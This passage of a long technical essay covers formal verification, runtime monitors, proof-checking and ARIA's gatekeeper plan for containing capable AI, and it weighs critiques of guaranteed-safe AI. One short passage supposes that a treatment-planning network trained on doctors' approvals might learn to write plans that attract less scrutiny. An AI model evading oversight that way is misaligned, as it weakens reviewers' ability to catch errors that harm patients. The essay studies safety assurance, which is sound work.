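| 3 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
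| 6 | 6 | 2 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Without the monitor, the car was at position 6 by the third step, but with it, the car repeats positions 1, 1 and 2 for as long as the wind keeps rising.

The tanh controller in the previous section gave the same guarantee, but someone had to build the network that way. A monitor also works with a finished network whose weights belong to another company. However, it can make the output jump suddenly, because it passes an output 1.24 above the target but replaces one 1.26 above it with the target.

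A network verifier has to cover every pair of readings in advance, but the monitor checks only the current pair. This takes a few additions and a comparison, however large the network is. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) recommends checking at run time, particularly where covering all cases beforehand would take exponential time.

The antibiotic device could also have a monitor that withholds any proposed dose that breaks the contract. This would prevent overdoses with any network, but a patient whose device rejects most doses would stay ill. Dalrymple accepts this kind of trade-off and wants the backup to be safe in more situations than the main controller, even if it does the task less well.

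### When a monitor is not enough

A correct command that arrives late can be dangerous. Suppose every command to the car, including the backup's, takes effect one step late. The wind shifts once, by 1, at the first step and then stays constant. The car's positions are 1, 2, 1, −3 and −7, so it is off the road at the fifth step. The monitor therefore needs a deadline, after which it sends the backup's output without waiting for the network.

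The monitor must also handle malformed outputs. A network can return "not a number", and in standard computer arithmetic every size comparison with that value is false. A monitor that rejects deviations of 1.25 or more would therefore let it through, whereas one that accepts only deviations below 1.25 would reject it.

The monitor also has to read correct inputs. With the faulty sensor from the earlier example, which always reads 4 too low, the car can still end up off the road while every command passes the monitor. Both theses propose using the monitor to check whether incoming data still fit the mathematical model of the environment. For the car, let r be the deviation of the last command from its target. The equations of motion give the next reading as

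s″ = r + d″ − 2e′ + e + e″

where d″ is the latest shift in the wind and e, e′ and e″ are the errors in three successive readings. If the wind and the sensor respect their limits, s″ is within 2 of r. The monitor knows r, so a larger difference proves that some limit no longer holds. A sensor that suddenly starts to read 4 too low always fails this test. But if its error grows by 0.01 at each step, the three errors cancel and the test never notices, although after 400 steps the sensor is also 4 off. Catching that fault takes a second source of information, such as another sensor.

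Finally, a safe fallback has to exist at every step. The car's backup assumes that the steering can change the velocity by any amount. If the steering can instead change the velocity by at most 2 per step, and the sensor is perfect, a safe controller still exists. The command −1.5s′ + s makes each position half the previous one plus the latest shift in the wind, so the car stays within 2 of the middle, and the command never exceeds 2 in size.

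Now suppose the monitor checks only whether the car will still be on the road one step later. A first gust of 1 puts the car at position 1, and the network returns 0. The next position can be at most 3, so the monitor accepts this output. A second gust puts the car at 3, moving outwards by 2 per step. The strongest possible correction only cancels that movement, and a third gust then takes the car to 4. At position 3, the monitor therefore has no safe output to substitute for the network's.

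The monitor should have rejected the 0 one step earlier. A sound monitor accepts an output only if the backup could still keep the system safe from every state that might follow. Checking this requires the same backward calculation that Păsăreanu and colleagues made for the taxiing aircraft. In some systems, no state is safe in this sense. If the steering could change the velocity by only 0.5 per step, it could never keep up with a wind that shifts by 1, and no monitor could keep the system safe.

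### Answers that come with a proof

The car's contract is easy to check because it is a single inequality. When an answer is harder to check, the network can supply evidence with it. Dalrymple wants black-box AI to do the hard search for proofs, while a checker simple enough for people to verify by hand accepts or rejects them. The evidence can then be checked without knowing how the model found it, as with the Lyapunov functions that networks proposed.

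Suppose a model outputs 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, along with the integers −3 and 7 as evidence. The checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 21. If the model gave 7 as the greatest common divisor instead, no pair of integers would pass the check, because every such sum is a multiple of 21.

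In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim by answering the verifier's questions. Suppose a colour-blind verifier wants proof that two balls differ in colour. The verifier puts the balls behind their back, randomly swaps them or leaves them as they were, shows them again, and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who can see a difference always answers correctly. If the balls are identical, the prover has to guess, and answers correctly in all 20 of 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

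Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to act as provers. Their verifier is an ordinary program that people write for one task, and it has to satisfy two conditions for every question:

- **Completeness:** some honest prover with the correct answer always convinces the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if the answer is wrong, no prover convinces the verifier with probability above s.

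Soundness holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and a complete description of the verifier. It is a property of the verifier, so it holds whichever network is the prover. It also applies to each individual answer, whereas a benchmark score of 90% gives no such assurance about any particular answer.

The success rate, however, does depend on the model. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if, on questions drawn from a given distribution, the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β. Such a model is correct with probability at least β − s. They trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers, and Papernotes' summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* gives its best acceptance rate as 96%. The check described above uses no randomness, so s is 0, and the other 4% of questions would get no accepted answer rather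 than a wrong one. If s is positive, asking again after each rejection raises the probability of accepting a wrong answer, to at most ns after n attempts.

The model can be trained in two ways. In the first, it imitates records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. Amit and colleagues prove that this training converges under assumptions that include convexity (roughly, an error surface with a single valley), which deep networks generally do not satisfy. In the second, the model interacts with the verifier, and training reinforces the replies that led to acceptance. Developers have since widely adopted a version of the second method for large language models. But soundness protects a user only if the verifier also checks the answer that the user receives, so a model trained with a verifier and then used without one is an ordinary unverified network.

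### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the division between search and checking to existing software. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, worked with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google fuzzing project. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to try to make it crash.

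The team turned the libraries' fuzz tests into formal statements for Claude to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude had to prove that each compiled test program exits normally on every input below 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). Fuzzing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

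The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. A person reading one line per second would need almost six years to read them all, but nobody has to, because Rocq checks them. Where a library had a bug, the statement to be proved was false, so Claude could not prove it until someone corrected the code. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One, in the widely used library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, which is a write beyond the memory set aside for some data.

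The guarantee has definite limits:

- It covers 239 test programs. An application that calls the same library in a way no test does could still crash.
- It covers only programs that do one thing at a time, so it excludes errors that arise when several threads share memory.
- It holds in a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors. A compiler produces different machine code for the processors in most laptops, and the proofs do not cover that code.
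- It does not make the results correct. A decompression library that returned the wrong file without crashing would pass.

Claude did go further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

Even with these limits, verification now takes much less labor. Anthropic notes that verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. The finished libraries contain no neural network. Claude worked on them beforehand, so replacing it with another model would not affect the guarantee. For tasks of this kind, the opaque component can stay out of the running system.

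A checker accepts any valid proof, including a proof of the wrong statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a case where the statement is easy to check. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, but the theorem fits on one line, and any mathematician can confirm that it is the right one. A software specification, by contrast, can run to many pages. Tolmach and Klaus conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models.

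### Which outputs can a program check?

A program can check an output if someone has stated exactly what makes it acceptable and the program has access to every fact that the statement mentions. Steering commands and drug doses meet these conditions well, because they can cause harm only through a few numbers whose effects an equation describes. Code meets them for the behaviour its specification covers. A program can check a delivery schedule against a model of the warehouses and lorries, but a strike that the model leaves out can still ruin the schedule.

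General advice does not meet the conditions for relying on output checks. Nobody can write down a formula for whether someone should change careers, and the right answer depends on the person's values and on events that have not happened yet. Checking a persuasive text sentence by sentence would not help much either, since an argument can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true.

A further problem is that a human checker may skip steps when tired or trusting. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. Soundness against every possible prover depends on that exactness, because no argument can make the algorithm skip a step.

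In research, only some aspects of an output can be checked formally. Lean can check a mathematical proof, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Ammann suggests that verification of scientific models may have to shift from checking correctness to checking consistency. For instance, a program could confirm that an epidemic model always accounts for everyone in the population, but only data can show whether its infection rate is right.

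Some tasks that rest on human judgment can still be partly checked. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider a long legal contract written by a language model, where a lawyer can judge any passage but reading them all is too expensive. They treat the lawyer as an oracle, a box that answers questions but whose workings are hidden. Standard interactive proofs do not carry over to computations that consult an oracle. An earlier result shows that no efficient proof system can cover all such computations, because if the outcome depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

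Chen and colleagues avoid this problem for robust tasks, where changing a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the outcome. To change the outcome, a dishonest model must falsify more than that fraction, so random checks will probably find a false answer. If ε is 1%, 500 random checks miss all the false answers less than 1% of the time, whether the task involves ten thousand answers or ten million. The full protocol also requires the model to prove that it asked the oracle the right questions. In the most efficient version for robust tasks, the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

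They argue that robustness is a natural assumption, since human judgments contain errors anyway, and that taking a majority vote among several people can often create it. This is plausible for an overall quality rating but doubtful for their own example, because one bad clause can ruin a contract. If the contract has 1,000 clauses, checking 100 at random would find the bad one only 10% of the time. Asking several lawyers about every clause guards against a lawyer's mistake, but the answers about the bad clause are still a tiny fraction of the total.

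### The gatekeeper plan

Safeguarded AI set out to put monitors and proof checking around the most capable AI systems. In his thesis, which ARIA first published in February 2024, Dalrymple starts from a weakness of testing: evaluators can try only finitely many prompts, so a user may still find a problem they missed. He wanted a bound on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite family of starting conditions.

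The proposed safeguard was a "gatekeeper", which frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, would help build in three ways. Some models would help experts define safety and write a world model, the mathematical description of the environment in which a guarantee is proved. A safety specification might limit the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Other models would search for proofs that a system met the specification, and a formally verified checker would check the proofs. A third process would train a controller that was easy to verify. A backup policy would take over whenever verification of the main policy failed.

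*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a May 2024 paper by Dalrymple and many co-authors, sets out the general framework of world model, specification and verifier, and ranks verification methods by how strong an assurance they give. Dalrymple placed the programme's goals at levels 7 to 9 on that scale. Level 7 includes an automated search for the worst case, and level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, which could come with a proof certificate.

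The political aim was to persuade countries and companies to use superhuman AI only inside such safeguards. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, this would be rational for them if the approach could make powerful AI safe to release within about 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. A successful demonstration, for example in balancing an electricity grid, was meant to convince them that both were achievable.

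In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year was more capable than he had expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills without a dedicated team, and that the programme would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Claude's library proofs, 11 months later, support this forecast for software but do not test it for world models of physical systems.

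ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, gives a further reason. The original demonstrations were supposed to offer a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, but developers had made high-risk AI openly available, contrary to the hypothesis that they might not. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

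Ammann's May 2026 thesis redirects £18 million originally intended for machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, where the programme is counting on category theory. Ammann calls timely international consensus on gatekeepers "less likely" and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. That choice has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

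None of the reasons for the change is a technical failure of the gatekeeper idea. But the programme has not demonstrated a learned controller that runs a major physical system better than existing methods and has a proven limit on the risk, which would have supported the idea. Ammann still lists such systems as a target for when the tools mature.

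## What does category theory add to ordinary contract reasoning?

ARIA's programme is still building its tools, which are based on category theory, but computer scientists have combined contracts without category theory since the 1980s. For a system that contains a neural network, category theory could make the system easier to describe, make proofs about one system reusable for another, or help prove something about the network itself. There is good evidence for the first benefit, little for the second and almost none for the third.

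### One rule for several kinds of machine

Someone who has proved a composition rule for deterministic machines usually has to go through much the same steps again for machines with several possible next states, and again for machines that change state at random. Capucci and Myers want to replace these separate proofs with one theorem and a short list of conditions.

For each kind of machine, a modeller specifies what counts as a change of state and when a change is safe. In a deterministic machine, the change is the next state, and it is safe if it meets the condition φ. If a machine has several possible next states, the change is the set of those states, and it is safe if they all meet φ. In a random machine, the change is a probability distribution over next states, and one natural definition of safe is that the next state meets φ with probability 1. If the definitions satisfy the theorem's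 conditions, the composition and substitution rules follow.

One condition is that if two boxes sit side by side and each changes safely, the pair must also change safely. This excludes some tempting definitions of safety. Suppose a random change counts as safe if the next state meets φ with probability at least 90%. If two independent boxes each meet φ with probability exactly 90%, both meet it with probability only 81%, so the change of the pair is not safe. Requiring 100% satisfies the condition. The modeller can check this with a one-line calculation before wiring up any particular system.

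So far the theorem has saved less work than this suggests. Capucci and Myers fully check the conditions only for deterministic machines, and they acknowledge that other researchers already had assume-guarantee rules for those. In future work they want to develop the case of partially observed Markov decision processes, which are random systems whose controller sees only part of the state. Lyapunov functions needed a separate construction because a Lyapunov certificate involves both a value and its rate of change, and the general method would set the rate to 0 whenever it replaced a value with a strictly larger one.

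### A common language for models

ARIA's case for category theory is mostly about software. As Ammann points out, engineers already have many modelling languages, including differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets (diagrams in which tokens move between places). Modelling a power grid with a neural controller requires several of them at once, for the grid's continuous physics, random demand and discrete software. A toolkit built around one language would exclude systems that require the others.

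The programme is betting on diagrams in the categorical sense, which are collections of objects related by specific rules. Circuits, Petri nets and the syntax trees of programs all fit this description, so the same software could in principle store, combine and check them. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) guesses at a similar reason, which is that software based on general mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. Capucci, who works on the programme, replied there that much of the work combines existing techniques, and that the novelty is mostly in doing all of it at once.

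Dalrymple had earlier supported a version of this idea for AI systems themselves. He wanted something like precise types for the components that matter to alignment, and wiring diagrams to combine them. He thought stronger guarantees would require this, and was less enthusiastic about stacking imperfect safeguards.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are not enough if the interfaces between components don't preserve the meaning of the data. A sensor's guarantee that its reading is accurate to within 0.25 metres is no use to a controller that treats the reading as feet.

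Fitting formalisms together still takes work, even with a common language. According to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), many teams of category theorists were designing formalisms for the programme, and integrating them would have been a huge job. ARIA has since cut most of these teams off from the main project, which now focuses on a software core, Libkind and Myers's theory of systems, and example applications.

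### A network as a continuous function

Ammann describes including neural networks in such a language as "less a semantic challenge than a practical one". A language's semantics determines what its expressions mean. A typical trained network with fixed weights is a continuous function, so in any language that has continuous functions, we can already name the network, place it in a diagram and state theorems about the result. In the crosswind example, the symbol f was enough to represent the network.

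In practice, a verifier needs the network's weights to calculate bounds, and the symbol f does not include them. In the antibiotic device, the weights form arrays of 5 × 128, 128 × 64 and 64 × 1 numbers. A language that described the network only as "a continuous function from five numbers to one" would omit them. Ammann therefore wants the language to expose these arrays, or tensors, to the algorithms that store and analyze networks.

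Daggitt and colleagues illustrate the size of this job. The format used by PyTorch, a standard library for training networks, has 3,500 operators. Earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside proof assistants supported three and still had trouble scaling.

Ammann's claim about semantics is correct, but it guarantees little, since we can name a function without knowing what it does. *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026), itself a work of category theory, makes the same point about wiring diagrams, which record the types of the wires and the connections but not the behaviour of the boxes. The paper also introduces a more flexible kind of diagram, because ordinary ones are too rigid for its examples, in which the connections adapt to the signals they carry.

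### Results with and without categorical machinery

The most complete safety proofs for systems with learned components come from other traditions.

| Method | What it has shown | Main basis | Trained network in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | A car and a drug-dosing device stay within limits forever | Functional programming, proof assistants, a network verifier | Yes |
| ScenicProver | Bounds on how often a brake and a drone fail | Contract algebra, Lean, simulation | No |
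| Supermartingale certificates | An agent crosses several rooms with a guaranteed probability | Probability theory | Yes |
| Certified lenses | Contracts combine along wiring diagrams | Category theory | No |
| Quantitative linear logic | Training produces networks that are easier to verify | Enriched category theory, then a network verifier | Yes |
| Functorial loop-drawing networks | Drawings join exactly as the input words do | Category theory, Agda | Yes |

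Daggitt and colleagues credit functional programming, which builds programs out of functions, with making their antibiotic proof feasible. Vehicle's type checker also handles a translation problem of the kind a common language should solve. In Agda, a statement such as "x ≤ 0" can be a true-or-false value that the proof assistant calculates. A statement about the network's output for every x has to be a proposition that someone proves, because Agda has no copy of the network to run. Vehicle's users write both in the same way, and the type checker infers from context which kind each must be. The type checker's code uses a monad, a structure programmers borrowed from category theory, but the proof that the car stays on the road needs only arithmetic and induction.

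ScenicProver relies on contract algebra, which treats contracts as objects to calculate with. One useful operation finds what a missing component must do. In the crosswind example, it gives the limit of 1.25 on the controller's deviation. ScenicProver uses a tool that computes such operations efficiently, which Incer, Badithela and colleagues present in *Pacti* (2023). *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) left open whether there was a sound way to extend testing from properties to contracts. Two years later, Vin and colleagues published rules that attach probabilities from tests to contracts. These rules are at least a partial answer.

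The two approaches overlap. Contract algebra orders contracts by strength, and any such ordering is a simple category, with at most one arrow from one object to another. A category theorist could therefore describe Pacti's operations in categorical terms without changing its results.

Quantitative linear logic is the best evidence that category theory adds something, since it did better than the other logics in Flinkow and colleagues' tests. The smooth maximum in its loss was already familiar in machine learning, so someone could have tried it without category theory. The theory gave every value of the loss a logical meaning, but the proofs about the trained networks still came from the verifier Marabou.

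*Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (Nye, 2025) makes the more ambitious claim that category theory can be used to build networks that cannot violate propositional logic. Its main theorem matches each logical theory with exactly one neural architecture. This can be true only if one architecture covers many different functions, since different functions can satisfy the same logical rules. For example, 1 − x and √(1 − x²) can both represent negation, because each exchanges 0 and 1, and applying either one twice returns the original number, as double negation requires. The guarantee covers whether a network's outputs are consistent, not whether they are true. At a red light, a car's network could assign 0 to "the light is red" and 1 to "the light is not red" without violating the logic, and the car would fail to stop.

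### Does any result in AI need category theory?

In *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*, Pierre R (October 2025) asked an online forum of category theorists a question from a professor who is also a category theorist. She wanted to know whether category theory is mainly a concise language for AI, or whether some important results would be impossible or much harder without its theorems. One reply pointed to a recent conference, but nobody named a particular theorem.

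Ryan Wisnesky, who runs a company that applies category theory to databases, compared it to group theory. Group theory applies to anything symmetric and category theory to anything compositional, but people are often clever enough to manage without either. He noted that database theorists spent years studying which query languages are closed under composition without thinking of it as category theory. James Deikun answered that hardly any theory applies to the AI that people use in practice. He thought that probably no important result there depends on category theory, but that this is very little evidence about whether one could. Baez thought applied category theory is often useful less for its theorems than for software, where the theorems may only show that the software makes sense.

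A handful of forum replies is weak evidence that no such theorem exists. The professor's standard is also very demanding, since mathematicians can usually prove a result in more than one way. An engineer would have good reason to use category theory if it halved the work, even when the work could be done without it.

Some critics reject formal verification for AI safety altogether, but their objections are not specific to category theory. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that some proposals would require an understanding of biology far beyond the state of the art. In an online discussion, *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, one objection is that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. One reply is that physicists do know the fundamental laws that govern everyday matter, and that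 engineers can design systems to be verifiable. This dispute is about world models, so it applies equally to proofs in Vehicle and proofs that use lenses.

### What evidence would settle it?

Someone could show that category theory can express systems with neural networks in practice by loading a trained controller and a model of its surroundings into a categorical tool. The tool would have to reproduce an existing simulator's results at a reasonable speed and pass the controller's weights to a verifier unchanged. ARIA's theory teams are responsible for defining languages that could support this. According to the programme's web page, these languages must cover world models, probabilistic specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates, among other things.

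The car and the antibiotic device both need induction over successive steps, yet each has a separate proof. To measure how much work reuse saves, a researcher could prove both from one categorical library, then add a car with random gusts and count what the new proof requires. If the new proof needs only a contract and a few short checks, the general theorem saves work. If it needs a new construction, as Lyapunov functions did, the theorem saves much less. Nobody has tested Capucci and Myers's rules this way, because nobody has built the tools they describe.

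Saving labour on proofs may also matter less now, since Claude Code wrote ScenicProver's drone proofs in minutes. A shared theorem would still reduce the number of definitions and assumptions people have to review, so a fair comparison should count those as well as lines of proof.

Helping to prove something about the network itself is the hardest test. Category theory can already describe part of what a verifier does. Let F(f) send an interval of inputs I to the smallest interval that contains all of f's outputs. For two layers f and g,

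F(g ∘ f)(I) ⊆ F(g)(F(f)(I))

This rule resembles the equation for a functor, with containment in place of equality. It guarantees that a verifier can pass intervals from layer to layer without missing any possible output, but it doesn't limit how much wider the final interval can be than the true one. For the two-ReLU controller, the final interval was 40 times as wide as the true one. Straight-line bounds and splitting into cases removed the excess width, and neither method came from the containment rule.

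ARIA does not expect its diagrams to supply these proofs either. For systems such as a power grid controlled by a neural network, Ammann looks to candidate certificates that networks generate. A categorical method that proved properties of trained networks where existing verifiers fail would be strong evidence that category theory contributes something. The photograph tasks that the winner of the 2026 verification competition left undecided would be a good first test.

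## When do the assumptions behind a guarantee fail in the real world?

Every guarantee so far is about a model. The proof that the car stays on the road concerns four numbers and the equations that update them, but a real car follows those equations only roughly. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) therefore separates an abstract guarantee, which holds in a model, from an operational guarantee, which holds for a physical system in its surroundings. If the abstract guarantee holds and the real system meets every assumption connecting the two, the operational guarantee also holds.

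A guarantee about a model made of boxes and wires assumes that the interfaces list every way in which a component affects the rest, that the world model covers whatever happens, and that the specification describes what people want. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the guarantee can fail even if every line of the proof is correct.

### Influences without a wire

Structural guarantees depend completely on the diagram being right. In the crosswind model, no network can affect the wind, because no wire leads from the network to the wind. On a real road, a lorry in the next lane can shelter the car, and how much depends on where the network has steered. The network therefore affects the wind that reaches the car, and a statement that was true for every f in the model is false on the road.

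The safety proof still holds with the lorry present, because it covers every sequence of wind shifts between −1 and 1, whatever causes them, including sequences that respond to the car's movements. If the lorry can add 0.2 to a shift, engineers can raise the limit to 1.2, which lowers the network's permitted deviation from 1.25 to 1.05. The two-ReLU network never deviates by more than 0.975, so it still passes. A worst-case proof remains valid despite a missing wire as long as the limits are wide enough to include the wire's effect.

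Probabilistic guarantees offer less protection. Suppose a network drafts treatment plans and 1% of them contain a serious error. A doctor reviews the plans and catches 90% of the errors. If a categorical model treats the doctor as a box with that fixed success rate, it predicts that one plan in 1,000 will get through with an error. But after months of good plans the doctor may start to skim, and if the success rate falls to 50%, five in 1,000 will get through. The plans are the only connection between the network and the doctor in the model, yet they would have changed the success rate that the model assumes is fixed.

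A better model would give the doctor a state, such as attentiveness, that each plan updates. Measuring how plans affect attentiveness would then require an experiment with doctors. If developers also train the network on the doctor's approvals, the relationship could change again, because the network might learn to write plans that attract less scrutiny.

### Data that change meaning on the way

A wire that is present can also lose part of what it should carry. Some cars and drones now use foundation models, large general-purpose networks that process text, images or both. In such a system, sensor data pass through a perception network, a scene description and a planner before reaching the motors. The October 2026 agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that uncertainty and background assumptions can disappear or change at each boundary, just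 as units of measurement can.

Suppose a vision network is 97% confident that the lane ahead is clear, but it sends the planner only "clear" or "not clear". There may be a proof that the planner never enters an occupied lane, but that proof assumes every "clear" message is true. If the confidence figure is accurate and the errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 100 such messages is false.

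Timing can cause similar trouble. The car's sensor measures its position to within 0.25. If every reading reaches the network one step late, it is still in the right units and within 0.25 of where the car was when the sensor measured it. But the car behaves exactly as it did when its commands took effect one step late, and leaves the road at the fifth step.

The agenda's remedy is to make interfaces specify much more: the vocabulary of objects, the units and coordinates, and each statement's period of validity, uncertainty and source. A component that reports a pedestrian should also report its evidence and the conditions in which it is reliable. When those conditions don't hold, it should output "unknown" instead of a guess. This helps only if the next component has a safe response to "unknown", such as handing over to a fallback controller.

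### Weather outside the model

The car's proof assumes that the wind never shifts by more than 1 in one step. If it shifts by 4, a car in the middle of the road is at position 4 before the network can react. The network may also fail to bring the car back, because its contract covers only readings up to 3.25. A network that meets the contract could respond to a reading of 4 by steering further away.

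A smaller violation may be harmless. With a perfect sensor and a controller that always hits its target, a shift of 2 takes the car only to position 2. But the original proof doesn't cover either case, so engineers who want the car to fail gently in a storm need a proof that covers storm conditions.

Tests have the same limitation. Suppose a car succeeds in 99% of tests, none in snow, and 5% of real journeys take place in snow. The tests then support an overall success rate of only 0.95 × 99%, or about 94%, because they provide no evidence about the snowy journeys. More tests without snow could not raise this figure above 95%.

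Li and colleagues give the general form of this assumption, which is that the data a system receives in use follow the same distribution as the data engineers used to design it. A program can compare the two while the system runs, but it can detect a change only after some of the new data arrive, and by then the system has already been operating outside its guarantee.

### What researchers leave unstated

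To find out which assumptions researchers state, Li and colleagues studied 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about protecting systems while they run.

The team developed its categories from the papers' wording. It recorded each guarantee, the assumptions behind it, and any stated consequence of an assumption failing. It looked for phrases such as "provided that" as well as the word "assume". It then gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, and adjusted the labels until new papers fitted without further changes. To check for consistency, it coded 10 to 20% of the material twice. In total, the team recorded 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

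The following shares are calculated from the survey's figures for individual labels and for the four groups that contain them.

| What the assumption concerns | Share of all labels |
|---|---|
| The choice of mathematical model | 35.5% |
| How well the model fits the real system | 14.3% |
| Physics, actuators and timing | 12.7% |
| Simulators, risk maps and other fixed tools | 10.0% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |
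| Surroundings and other agents | 7.1% |
| The starting state | 6.0% |
| Neural networks | 4.0% |
| Human behaviour, faults and attacks | 1.9% |

The 4% for neural networks is weak evidence of a gap by itself, since a paper about a system without a network needs no such assumption. Stronger evidence is that most guarantees for systems with networks relied on general assumptions, such as the network being a smooth function. When such a guarantee fails, it is hard to tell whether the network was responsible.

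General assumptions can be enough, though. The theorem about the car assumes only that the network satisfies its contract, and adding details about layers or weights would not make it stronger. But to rely on the theorem, someone has to check that the trained network satisfies that contract.

The results for sensing are more worrying. Li and colleagues found that papers often left out how accurate and reliable the sensors had to be, even when the guarantee directly depended on measurements, and they suggest that many analyses take good sensing for granted. Their example of better practice is a proof by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay that a system is safe if at most k of any m successive measurements go missing. An engineer can check that condition against a real sensor's records.

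Many safety guarantees, like the car's, also held only from certain starting states.

The survey's label for the choice of model was broad, so it may have included some assumptions about sensors and networks. Researchers may also have checked conditions that they left out of the 104 papers for lack of space. The survey is therefore better evidence of how researchers report assumptions than of how engineers build systems.

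Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state limits on noise, delay and missing data, and show how the guarantee changes as those limits loosen. For the car, each additional 0.1 of sensor error lowers the network's permitted deviation by 0.3, until it reaches zero at an error of about 0.67.

### Specifications that permit harm

Even with a complete interface and an accurate world model, a system may meet its specification and still hurt someone. The car's controller steers towards the middle of the road. If a person is standing there, it steers towards the person, and the proof that the car stays within 3 units of the middle remains valid.

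A less obvious gap is in Dalrymple's example specification, which covers only people who would have been unharmed if the AI controller had done nothing. Suppose a storm is about to cut off a hospital's power, and a controller running the grid could reroute electricity to the hospital but does not. The controller has still met the specification, because the patients would also have lost power if it had done nothing. But perhaps no controller could meet a rule that counted every injury, because storms hurt people whatever the grid does. So somebody has to decide which preventable harms the controller is responsible for.

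Before proving anything about the system, a team can test the specification with little effort. They can write down outcomes that everyone agrees are unacceptable, such as the dark hospital, and check that the specification rejects them. This catches only the failures that somebody has imagined, but those include many of the embarrassing ones.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification and argues that AI has made it mainstream within a year. But Keles isn't reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people use the phrase for many different things and verified systems can still have bugs. The phrase would be more useful if people always stated the property, the model and the assumptions along with it.

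### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed an infrastructure in which DNA-synthesis machines, drones and data-centre chips would not run without a proof of safety. Andrew Dickson objected in his August 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that no physical machine then in use had such a guarantee.

The essay's main comparison is with Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out design errors in the landing software. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

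Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would also be hard to get, since a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. The FAR.AI talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

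Defenders reply that physicists know the laws of everyday matter. This is a good reply for bridges and circuits, since engineers also have precise models of materials and other higher-level phenomena, but it is weak for viruses, because knowing the laws does not make it feasible to simulate a human body.

A guarantee often needs a limit instead of a prediction. The car's proof uses a bound on how fast the wind can change, with no weather forecast. Similarly, a DNA-synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that is not on an approved list, and proving that it does so would involve no biology. Biologists would still have to choose the list, and the machine would refuse most new sequences, including useful ones. The disagreement is therefore about whether limits cautious enough to be true still leave the machine useful.

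Part of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". Dickson takes most advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a quantitative guarantee relative to a world model, which could be a small but nonzero probability of harm. Dickson would call that an estimate, which is fair when the system's world model is itself uncertain.

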